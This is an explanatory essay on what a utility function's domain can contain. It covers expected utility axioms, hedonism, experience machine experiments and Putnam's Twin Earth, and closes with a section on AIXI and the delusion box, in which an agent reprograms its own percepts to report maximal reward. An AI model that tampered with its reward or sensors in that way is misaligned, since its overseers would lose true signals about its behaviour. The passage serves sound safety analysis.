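# The domain of an agent's utility function: which states of the world it can evaluate

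## What a utility function is and what it can be applied to

A utility function assigns a real number to each object in a set, called its domain, with higher numbers for the objects that an agent prefers. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, most often a person. Utility functions are the central tool of decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that a gambler should consider what money is worth to him rather than the amount, since £1000 is worth more to a pauper than to a rich man.

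The mathematics works the same way whatever the domain contains, and textbook examples include sums of money, holidays and the weather on the day of a picnic. But the domain limits what an agent can care about. If it contains only the agent's own feelings, a change in the world that doesn't affect those feelings cannot matter to the agent.

### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. Most philosophers accept something similar, treating a preference as a judgement that explains the agent's choices. Many economists use the word for the choice itself, so someone who takes tea when coffee is available prefers tea by definition. The difference matters when the domain includes things nobody has ever had to choose between, such as complete histories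 of the universe. A preference between two such histories can only be a judgement, or a guess about what the agent would choose if it could.

If an agent can rank a finite set of objects from worst to best, allowing ties, it is easy to number them in the same order. These numbers represent only the order, which is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of two objects numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of objects numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four objects in the same order but makes the averages 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

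The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way round this in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Their method uses lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and an outcome is whatever results from a choice and matters to the agent for its own sake. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

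EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities. If she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is therefore 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this choice of scale to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, which are set by convention, but once these are fixed, every other reading follows.

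This procedure assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences make the assumption true. There are four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
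- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives A with that same probability and otherwise C.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, where a > 0.

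All four conditions have critics. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars. Many people deny this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would also cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence conflicts with the choices many people make in a pair of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Completeness matters most for the question of the domain. It is a mild condition when the objects are investment portfolios, but much less mild when they include any state of affairs, because the agent must then be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. The theorem also requires that, for any two lotteries in the set, every gamble between them belongs to the set as well, so each object added to the domain commits the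 agent to many more comparisons.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof of the VNM theorem does not depend on what the outcomes are. abramdemski's *VNM Theorem* starts with "some set of outcomes" and builds gambles from them. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a teaching page for economics students, states explicitly that outcomes "could be anything", whether amounts of money, goods or events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses a slightly narrower definition, in which outcomes are the objects of non-instrumental preferences. If someone wants a hammer only to hang a picture, the hammer is not one of her outcomes. But this definition still doesn't limit what kinds of things an agent can prefer for their own sake.

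Later theorems differ in the domain over which they define the preference relation, as Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*. Leonard Savage's theory starts from preferences over acts, which lead to different outcomes in different states of the world. Richard Jeffrey's theory treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. Under both theories, someone still has to decide what the agent's desires are about.

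A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that decision. It builds on de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), which contrasts two things an agent might want to maximise: its own pleasure minus its pain, and the number of living humans. Suppose an epidemic has reached a town of 1,000 people and its doctor can leave or stay. She foresees three possible futures.

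| Future | Doctor's pleasure minus pain | Townspeople alive afterwards | Probability if she leaves | Probability if she stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable year, epidemic runs its course | 10 | 800 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Tiring year, epidemic slows | 6 | 900 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Miserable year, epidemic stops early | −4 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the utility of each future is pleasure minus pain, leaving has an expected utility of 0.7·10 + 0.2·6 + 0.1·(−4) = 7.8 and staying has 0.1·10 + 0.3·6 + 0.6·(−4) = 0.4, so the doctor should leave. If utility is instead the number of people alive, leaving has an expected utility of 0.7·800 + 0.2·900 + 0.1·1,000 = 840 and staying has 0.1·800 + 0.3·900 + 0.6·1,000 = 950, so the doctor should stay.

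Both rankings satisfy all four conditions. Each compares lotteries by a single number, so each is complete and transitive. Continuity holds because expected utility passes through every value in between as the odds shift gradually from a worse future to a better one. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, shrinks the gap between their expected utilities without reversing it. The argument works for any assignment of numbers to the three futures, including one that adds a weighted count of survivors to the doctor's own pleasure. With that utility function, she stays if one survivor counts for more than about 0.067 units of her pleasure (the 7.4 units she gives up, divided by the 110 extra people she expects to live). Expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer one of these doctors to another.

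De Blanc calls a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals that the agent's mind receives. A world-determined function may depend on any feature of the future, whether or not the agent ever perceives it. The theorem does not imply that every agent's utility must be perception-determined, though some people hold that view.

### Candidates for the domain

Economists traditionally assign utility to material goods, and everyday speech does much the same: people want tea, or a larger flat. *Utility*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives a reason to look further. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea locked away in a safe would not satisfy her. Her desire concerns how things are, with the tea as one part of that. This leaves five main candidates, each with an example of a function that someone might define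 on it:

- Percepts, the single units of sensory input that an agent receives. A heating controller might score each thermometer reading by how close it is to 20 degrees.
- Mental states, such as being in pain or enjoying a meal. Pleasure minus pain is a function on these.
- World states, each of which describes the whole world at one moment. The number of humans alive at noon tomorrow depends on a world state.
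- World histories, complete descriptions of how the world goes over all time. A function on histories can give weight to whether someone kept a promise made ten years before.
- Propositions, claims that can be true or false and need not describe the world completely. That it will not rain tomorrow is a proposition, and a person planning a picnic may give it a high number without any view about the rest of the universe.

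Of the first four, world histories are the most permissive choice, because a world history settles what state the world is in at each moment, what every mind in it feels and what signals every agent receives. Anyone with a function on percepts or mental states can therefore turn it into a function on histories that ignores everything else in them, but the reverse is often impossible. Two histories may feel exactly alike to the doctor and differ by two hundred deaths that she never hears of, and any function of her mental states must give them the same value. World histories are also the most demanding choice of the four, since no actual agent could describe even one in full. Propositions avoid that demand, but their value generally depends on what the agent believes as well as on what it wants. For example, how good it would be to win a lottery depends partly on what the winner thinks she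 would do with the money.

### Describing, calculating and faring well

How much an agent must be able to describe depends on what we take a utility function to be. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that people who apply decision theory usually take probabilities and utilities as given and calculate which act is best, whereas the standard justifications start with the agent's preferences and derive a probability function and a utility function that fit them. In these justifications, utilities are mathematical constructs. Thoma calls this view constructivist and contrasts it with a realist view, which treats utility as a psychological quantity. Most modern realists take that quantity to be the strength of a desire. For a constructivist, an agent whose preferences violate the axioms of decision theory has no utility function. Thoma adds that an agent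 whose preferences satisfy the axioms already maximises expected utility by acting on them, so telling her to maximise it gives her nothing more to do.

If a utility function only describes behaviour, the agent need not understand the things in the function's domain. An economist can fit a function over shopping baskets to a customer who has never done arithmetic. But behaviour alone does not determine the domain. *Utility* argues that no pattern of behaviour can by itself violate the rule of maximising expected utility, because one can always suppose that the agent has a basic desire to behave that way. A doctor who stays in the town might care about the survivors, her own peace of mind, or staying itself. An observer can choose between these hypotheses only with further assumptions about what she believes and wants. Such assumptions are often safe, like the assumption that players at a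 world chess tournament want to win.

An agent that computes with its utility function, by contrast, must be able to represent each object it evaluates and work out a number from that representation. The doctor has to picture the three futures before she can count the survivors in them. Most difficulties about domains concern such agents.

On either reading, utility differs from welfare, which is how well the agent's life goes for the agent. The two ideas share a word because Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of utilitarianism, thought of utility as pleasure and the absence of pain, and used it both to say which acts are right and to explain what motivates people. Thoma points out that if decision theory kept this definition, so that rationality meant maximising one's own expected pleasure, nobody could ever rationally give up some of her own happiness for somebody else's.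 *Utility* describes a person in an abusive relationship who has been manipulated into wanting, above all, to please her partner. What she does is bad for her, yet it may serve her desires well. The fault lies in those desires, and we can say so only if utility measures what she wants and welfare measures something else. Two people can also agree about every lottery over the three cities while one is delighted with Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. The same utility function represents both people, so it cannot show which of them is better off.

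### The agent's ontology

An agent that evaluates futures needs a model of the world to predict them. The agent's ontology is the set of states and objects that this model uses. The doctor's second utility function makes sense only because her ontology includes people, a town and a difference between being alive and being dead. The heating controller's ontology might include only temperatures and times. One could write "number of people alive" into the controller's program, but nothing in its model would correspond to the phrase. A more detailed model does not necessarily help, because an agent that represents every molecule in the town still needs a way to tell which collections of molecules are living people before it can count them.

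What can be in the domain of a utility function depends on whether there is any good reason to confine it to the agent's own experience, and on how much of the world an agent with limited powers can compute, conceive of and describe. A separate question is what determines the numbers in the part of the function that deals with right and wrong. If the doctor prefers futures in which nobody is treated unjustly, her utility function must give those futures higher numbers. One view holds that "unjustly" stands for a particular question whose answer does not change when her opinions do, so she can be mistaken about her own moral preference. On the rival view, the preference is whatever she states or endorses, and she may revise it later.

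## Whether an agent can value anything beyond its own experience

One argument for confining a utility function to the agent's own experience is that the world can influence a person's decisions only through her mind. A false rumour of an epidemic can make the doctor stay in the town, but a real epidemic she has never heard of cannot. The conclusion is that every agent's utility function must be perception-determined, a claim de Blanc calls perceptually determined utility. He sets out the argument in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* in order to reject it.

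### The argument from screening off

The argument borrows an idea from probability theory. One fact screens off a second from a third if, once we know the first, learning the second tells us nothing more about the third. In symbols, C screens off A from B when

P(B | A and C) = P(B | C)

Suppose a doctor can't see whether her patients have an infection and relies on a test that comes out positive for 90% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones. She prescribes a drug to 95% of patients who test positive and 5% of those who test negative, regardless of whether they are infected. Infection and prescription are then correlated, with 86% of infected patients getting the drug against 14% of healthy ones. But among patients who test positive, infected and healthy people get it equally often. The test result screens off the infection from the prescription, because the infection affects what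 the doctor does only through the result.

The argument that de Blanc rejects applies this to the mind. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The state of an agent's mind when it decides screens off the state of the outside world from its decision.
2. The utility function helps to produce the decision, so it can respond only to states of the agent's mind.
3. The domain of the utility function therefore contains mental states and no world states.
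4. When the agent chooses between outcomes, it therefore compares the experiences it expects to have, and cannot compare consequences outside itself.

Someone may object that she would willingly die to save other people. A defender of the argument replies that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life. De Blanc doubts that anybody can feel that much so quickly. He suspects that brains register joy and pain with something like tally marks instead of digits, which would limit how much they can register, though he admits he has no good reference for this. Even if he is right about human psychology, the argument is about what any agent could value.

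The first step is hard to deny if "mind" covers everything in the agent that affects its choice, but a later step is a problem. De Blanc describes an agent as calculating expected utility entirely in its present mind, from futures that it models there. An agent that cares only about pleasure and pain finds itself in each modelled future and checks how it feels. But an agent could just as well count the people in that future, or the people with ice cream cones. The inputs to the calculation have to be in the agent's present mind, but that doesn't mean they must describe its future mind. The doctor in the epidemic can therefore use either column of her table, her own pleasure or the number of survivors, since both are in a model she has already built.

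The argument would also exclude too much, because it would keep the doctor's future pleasure out of her utility function along with the survivors. Next year's pleasure lies outside her present mind, just as the survivors do, and given her present state, neither makes any further difference to tonight's decision. No one accepts the same reasoning about belief. The Moon affects an astronomer's beliefs only through her mind, yet those beliefs are about the Moon, and they are false if the Moon is not as she thinks.

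None of this requires an agent to have a world-determined utility function. A commenter on de Blanc's essay objected that he had not refuted perception-determined utility, since a domain cannot be refuted. The commenter is right that an agent could coherently value only the number of paperclips it perceives in its field of vision and be indifferent to the rest of the universe. But as another reader said in reply to a similar complaint, de Blanc was disputing the specific inference that because we evaluate things with our minds, we can care only about states of our minds. A third commenter objected that an agent must reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it can apply a world-determined function. This objection concerns how the agent computes a value and leaves open what the value is about.

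### The hedonist's fallback

Even if agents in general can value things outside themselves, humans might not. Psychological egoism is the view that people ultimately want only their own good, and psychological hedonism is the version that equates that good with pleasure and the absence of pain. *Utility* classes such views as, at most, contingent facts about humans, because we can easily imagine a mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children or a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Hedonists reply that no real person knowingly makes such a sacrifice, and that anyone who gives up her own good for others wrongly believes she will be better off.

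A hedonist could also accept that such agents are possible but call them irrational. In decision theory, though, an agent is rational if its choices make sense given its beliefs and desires. If a person wants to reduce animal suffering and knows that eating less meat would do so, it makes sense for her to eat less meat, even if she expects no pleasure from it.

De Blanc's commenters suggested subtler explanations for a person who says she would die for others. One proposed that she says this because she now enjoys thinking of herself as that sort of person, and that when the moment comes, losing this self-image would seem more painful than dying. Another pointed to survivor's guilt, which can last a lifetime.

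Guilt and a damaged self-image are future experiences, so a function of pleasure and pain can include them. But suppose a person always picks the future that is most pleasant to think about at the time of choosing, and let h(f) be how pleasant she finds the thought of future f. Then h is a function on futures. If the thought of a future pleases her more when more people survive in it, h depends on the number of survivors, including any she will never hear about. She chooses by pleasure, but her preferences are still world-determined. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew the underlying distinction in *Principia Ethica* (1903), using the example of a glass of port. The idea of drinking it may give a person pleasure and so cause him to want it, but he is trying to get the port, not the pleasure he already feels.

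An older reply is that a desire can be mine without being for something of mine. Every desire that moves me is mine, and acting on it may satisfy me, but this is as true of the desire that strangers survive as of the desire for a hot bath. An egoist who counts every motivated act as selfish because the person wanted to do it has made egoism true by definition, and no longer disagrees with anyone about what people care about.

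Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the most influential reply in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He argued that the pleasure people feel when they get what they want presupposes a desire for something other than that pleasure. Someone who is delighted to hear of a friend's recovery must already have wanted the friend to recover, or the news would not have pleased her. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson object in *Unto Others* (1998) that she might want the recovery only because she has learned that such news makes her happy, much as people want coins for what they can buy. Butler's argument shows that people want things in the outside world, but not that they want them for their own sake, which a utility function on outcomes requires.

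Experiments can narrow that gap. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and asked whether they would take her place. Some could leave after two of the ten trials, while others expected to watch all ten. If people help only to spare themselves an unpleasant sight, those who can easily leave should mostly do so. Among students who had learned that Elaine was unlike them, only 18% of those who could easily leave offered to help, against 64% of those who couldn't. But among students who believed that Elaine shared their values and interests, which the experimenters expected to increase empathy, 91% of those who could easily leave offered to help. An egoist can still say that these students helped to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. Testing that explanation requires a case in which the agent won't feel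 guilty because it won't know what happened.

### Choices the agent will forget

One of de Blanc's commenters asked whether you would kill someone for $100 if you would afterwards be drugged or hypnotised into forgetting it and could never find out. A person who values only her own experience should apparently accept, since she would be left with only the money. Others thought very few people would agree for $100, though one said many of his acquaintances would for $100,000. Another would not trust anyone who claimed they could remove the consequences so cheaply.

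Even a pure hedonist might refuse to kill someone for $100, because the horror she would feel at the time outweighs anything she could buy with the money. Offering a sum large enough to outweigh the horror rules out this explanation for a refusal. But someone who accepts the larger amount need not be a hedonist, because she may care about the victim's life and care about the money more.

A second commenter's example avoids the problem by making the caring choice the painful one. Your best friend is dying, and you have two pills but can use only one. If he swallows pill A, he recovers, but he gives off a pheromone that convinces you for the rest of your life that he died, and you never meet him again. If you swallow pill B, he dies, but you remain convinced that he is well and living on another planet, and you occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him.

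Most people would presumably choose pill A. A function of pleasure and pain ranks pill B higher, because B brings years of contentment and A brings years of grief. The hedonist can reply that people choose A because choosing B would feel dreadful, but that feeling would last only until the pill took effect. They would be accepting decades of grief to avoid a few minutes of guilt. Unless the brief feeling is improbably intense, as in the story of the martyr's last moments, someone who chooses A wants her friend to be well and is willing to feel worse for it.

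A third commenter objected that hallucinations indistinguishable from the friend might be as conscious as he is. Whatever produces the conversations would then have to do much of his thinking, and pill B would replace him instead of merely deceiving you. The contrast is restored if the hallucinations are short and undemanding.

Economists have run a milder version with real participants. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) registered an experiment in which people choose on behalf of a man called Alex, who will only sometimes learn whether he got what he preferred. The experimenters also vary whether Alex expects to get it, and tell participants what he expects. Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* reports on an experiment that also asks people to choose for others. It classes 42% of participants as treating a person's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22%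 as treating it as dependent only on his beliefs, and 29% as giving weight to both. So most of them would give someone what he wants even if he would never find out, though the study directly measures their views of his welfare and only indirectly measures their own desires.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the best-known case of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and revised it in 1989. A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. In the later version, you must decide whether to enter it for the rest of your life, and you will not remember having entered. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines and offer them to everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Nozick expected most people to refuse and thought they would be right to.

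Philosophers have mainly used the machine against hedonism about welfare, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. They argue that if most people care about living in contact with reality, the best explanation may be that such contact is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also treats the case as a counterexample to psychological hedonism, since most people who consider it choose the option with less pleasure. This second argument requires only that some people's choices depend on contact with reality, whether or not that contact is good for anyone.

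In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published an experiment that reversed the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger comes to your door and explains that your whole life has been a computer program in an experience machine, and you must decide whether to be unplugged. De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates, in three groups of 24, what they would choose. He told one group nothing about their lives outside, another that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. About half of the first and third groups chose to stay in the machine, as did nearly all of the supposed prisoners.

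De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. On this account, people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they are already outside it, and many would also refuse to leave if they were already inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13% chose reality in the reversed case, but that figure comes from the prison group alone. It may exaggerate the effect, since people may well want to avoid prison whatever they think of the status quo. When De Brigard told a further group that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay in the machine.

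In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers then tried to measure the bias. He gave seven scenarios to first-year students of marketing and philosophy, with each student seeing only one. Of the 79 students given Nozick's original scenario, 66 chose reality. Rewriting the scenario to remove distractions, such as worries that the machine might break down, lowered the share who chose reality by 16 percentage points. It fell by another 12 points when Weijers asked what a stranger named Boris should do, and by 12 more when Boris had already spent half his life in a machine. In this last scenario, 55% thought Boris should connect. Weijers concluded that it was the least biased scenario and that it gave no strong evidence for or against theories that welfare consists of mental states.

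In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) surveyed American adults recruited online. He described a machine that serves one person and contains no other real people, only improved versions of the user's favourite people and some new ones. He asked participants to ignore the effects on others and say what would be best for themselves. Of 140 people, 42% thought they should enter. He told 101 others that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever the participants decided. Of these 101, 68% thought they should enter.

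| Study | Scenario | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's machine | 79 students | 84% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, no details of real life | 24 students | 54% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, really a prisoner | 24 students | 13% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, really a rich artist | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | A stranger who has spent half his life inside | 77 students | 45% |
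| Weijers (2018) | Machine for one person | 140 US adults | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 US adults | 32% |

These numbers vary greatly with the wording of the question, and comparisons between studies are rough. De Brigard's groups were small and he did not give them Nozick's own scenario, so nobody can say how much of the gap between his students and Weijers's comes from the question and how much from the people. Weijers's 2018 results come from workshop slides, and his machine also spares its user every health problem, which is an extra reason to enter. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of their participants would accept a machine but 53% would take a pill with similar benefits. The pill changes how a person feels but not how she perceives the world, so taking it may be a different choice from entering a machine.

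Philosophers don't seem to answer much more consistently than laypeople. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) gives evidence that professionals are not immune to these biases. Some participants who rejected the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Löhr also found that, among participants who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople had ignored a condition of the story or added something to it.

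### What the machine results imply for the domain

Stevenson (2018) reports in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists have used these experiments to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their theory. They have a case about welfare. But the evidence bears differently on what people can value, because some answers that spoil a test of welfare are the ones to look for when testing whether people can value anything beyond their own experience.

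Some philosophers in Löhr's study refused Nozick's experience machine because they could not ignore a husband and son. Students in Weijers's study cited their responsibilities to others. For someone investigating welfare, these people misunderstood the exercise, because Nozick asked his readers to set such duties aside. But if a woman gives up a lifetime of bliss for her family, even though she would never notice their absence, no function of her own future experience can represent her preferences. The drop from 58% to 32% in Weijers's later study also suggests that much of what people value in reality is contact with particular people, which a perfect imitation of a sister, for example, doesn't provide.

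Status quo bias is harder to interpret, because it may be an error or a genuine preference for the life one already has. If it is a plain error, like misreading a price, then the choices it distorts are poor evidence about anybody's utility function. But the preference can be genuine. In an example from *Utility*, Emily won't pay £70 to see her favourite band, buys a neighbour's ticket for £50, and then refuses to sell it for £70. By then she has made plans and is looking forward to the evening, so giving up the ticket is worse for her than never having had one, though many social scientists would say that she contradicts herself. People inside De Brigard's machine have plans and attachments too. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence, and people may want to avoid gambling with their whole lives whatever kinds of outcome they care about.

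Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the refusal to enter the experience machine has a hedonistic source, because pleasure shapes all of our desires as they form. Suppose he is right, and a man values honesty only because his parents praised him for it as a child. He may still want to be honest now, when nobody will praise him and a lie would be more comfortable. We cannot infer which futures he prefers from how he came to have the desire.

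A cleaner test compares two lives with the same amount of pleasure. In 2006, Roger Crisp asked readers to compare a rich and successful life with one that feels exactly the same but takes place in an experience machine. Shelly Kagan made a similar comparison in 1994 between a businessman whose family and colleagues love him and one whose family and colleagues only pretend to. Anyone who prefers the first life in either pair has a utility function that depends on more than their own experience.

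In a 2017 study by Richard Rowland, over 90% of participants said that a stranger choosing between two equally pleasant lives should take the real one. He didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, so some may have been indifferent. Critics add that a person with any doubt about hedonism loses nothing by picking the real life, so her choice is weak evidence that reality is good for her. It is much stronger evidence that the domain of her utility function extends beyond her own experience, because even a person who chooses reality as a hedge ranks one life above another that feels exactly the same.

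### How a desire can concern something outside the head

De Blanc's diagnosis assumes that the doctor's model contains something that stands for the people of the town. This is a state of her brain, so what makes it about those people? The usual answer in modern philosophy of mind is that it depends partly on how the brain state is connected to things around her. The standard argument for this is in Hilary Putnam's paper *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975).

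Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that a different liquid fills its lakes and comes out of its taps. The liquid looks, tastes and behaves like water, and the inhabitants call it "water", but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, Oscar lives on Earth and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth. (Philosophers set aside the fact that human bodies are mostly water.) Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O while his twin's refers to XYZ, although everything inside the two men is the same. The difference must come from the liquid that each man and his neighbours have been dealing with, which is outside them.

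Putnam's conclusion about words carries over to desires. Suppose that Oscar wants his flask to contain water for its own sake. (If he were only thirsty, he might be content with anything that quenched his thirst.) In 1750 he can't describe the difference between H₂O and XYZ, yet if someone secretly replaces the contents of his flask with XYZ, he no longer has what he wanted, even though his experience is the same. We can give futures in which his flask holds H₂O a utility of 1 and those in which it holds XYZ a utility of 0, and reverse the numbers for his twin. The two men then have different utility functions, and neither function is perception-determined.

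Oscar and his twin will nevertheless behave alike. Each is certain that the lake in front of him contains what he calls "water", which means H₂O for Oscar and XYZ for his twin, so filling his flask there has an expected utility of 1 for each of them. Their beliefs differ in the same way as their desires, and the differences cancel out. An economist who fitted utility functions to their behaviour would have no reason to give them different ones.

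Tyler Burge extended the argument in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). In his main example, a man with arthritis in several joints comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. In that community the man would not be thinking about arthritis, and what he tells the doctor would be true.

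Burge's case goes further than Putnam's because it applies the point directly to the contents of thoughts, and because the difference depends on how other speakers use a word instead of on the chemistry of a lake. Suppose the man wants his arthritis to go away, and his joints recover while his thigh still hurts. He has got what he wanted in the actual community, though he'd deny it until the doctor corrects him, but not in the imagined one. If Burge is right, a person who knows all about his own body can still be wrong about whether a future satisfies his desire, because he only partly understands the concept he is using.

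Philosophers call content of this kind wide, since it depends on the agent's surroundings. Many found it odd that wide content should explain behaviour, because Oscar and his twin reach for their flasks with the same movements, and identical nerves and muscles cause those movements. Jerry Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that psychology therefore needs narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the agent, so exact duplicates must share it. He proposed that narrow content is a function that takes an agent's surroundings and returns a wide content. For the thought that Oscar and his twin both express with the word "water", this function returns H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Another proposal identifies narrow content with a description that both men could give, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes around here". The words "around here" refer to a different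 place for each of them, so this proposal needs an account of desires about oneself.

Narrow content does not imply perception-determined utility. The description above is about a liquid and some lakes. If Oscar wants his flask to hold the liquid that fills the lakes around him, and someone swaps that liquid for an imitation, he fails to get what he wants without noticing. The contents of his head determine which narrow desire he has, but the desire is about things outside his head. The argument from screening off also conflates these two things, because it treats where a decision is made as settling what the decision is about.

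Not everyone agrees that narrow content explains everything we want explained. It may account for Oscar's arm moving towards the flask. But if someone asks why people in his village always end up with H₂O in their kitchens, the natural answer is that they want water and know where to find it, and this answer uses wide content. Wide content also has an awkward consequence, which philosophers discuss as slow switching. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. At first his desires still concern H₂O. After he has spent many years drinking, buying and talking about XYZ, his word "water" would plausibly refer to XYZ, and what he wants would have changed without his noticing or changing his mind.

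The same reasoning applies to the experience machine. Someone who has spent her whole life in one learned the word "sister" from a simulated sister. On Putnam's view, her desire to see her sister again may concern that simulated person, or whatever in the machine produces her. If so, a participant who chooses to stay in De Brigard's machine need not value pleasant experience above reality. She may want to stay with the people she knows, who don't exist outside the machine.

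The choice between wide and narrow content therefore affects how finely the domain divides the world more than whether it reaches beyond experience. On the wide view, Oscar in 1750 prefers one future to another even though he lacks the concepts to say how they differ, so the domain of his utility function contains distinctions that his ontology does not. On the narrow view, the domain contains only distinctions he could draw himself, such as whether the liquid in his flask is the same as the liquid in the lake.

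## Computing utility from observations or from a model of the environment

Oscar can want water even though he cannot tell from his senses whether his flask holds any. An agent that calculates utility needs a way to assign a number to a future, and its only data are its own actions and sensor readings. The simplest design applies the utility function directly to the sensor readings. Another design uses the data to infer what the world is like, then applies the utility function to the result. Agents of the two designs can behave very differently once they can interfere with their own sensors.

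### Agents defined by their interaction history

In the standard formal setting, the agent performs an action a and receives a percept o at each time step. The interaction history h is the sequence of all its actions and percepts so far. A utility function u gives every possible history a number between 0 and 1.

The agent's hypotheses about its environment are computer programs that take actions as input and return percepts. It starts with a prior probability for each program, discards those whose output conflicts with the percepts it has received, and uses the rest to predict. It then evaluates actions by looking ahead:

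v(ha) = Σ P(o | ha)·v(hao), summed over the possible percepts o

v(h) = w·u(h) + the highest v(ha) among the available actions a

The first line averages over the percepts that might follow action a. The second multiplies the utility of the history reached at that point by a weight w, which depends on how far ahead the history lies, and adds the value of the best action from there. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

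The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). It gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Every percept includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the utility of a history is the latest reward in it. Steps up to a fixed horizon have weight 1 and later steps have weight 0, so AIXI maximises the expected sum of the rewards it receives up to that horizon. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study what an ideal learner would do.

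AIXI's utility depends only on its percepts, because the reward is part of the percept. Theorists have also tried giving AIXI other utility functions, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a general class of them. But *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still includes a formalism in which utility depends only on observations and adds up over time.

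### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what such agents would do if they could rewrite their own percepts. They imagined a delusion box that sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. The environment sends a percept, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result. The agent chooses d as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but an agent like AIXI can program it to report a reward of 1 at every step.

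The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), restates the argument as two inequalities. Let P be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that the box exists, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if it doesn't use an existing box. Then, per step:

value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

The first line assumes that an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there gets nothing. The second assumes that if there is no box, an agent that doesn't try gets the maximum reward of 1. Both assumptions favour leaving the box alone. Even so, using it is better whenever P > rP + 1 − P, which rearranges to P(2 − r) > 1, or

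P > 1/(2 − r)

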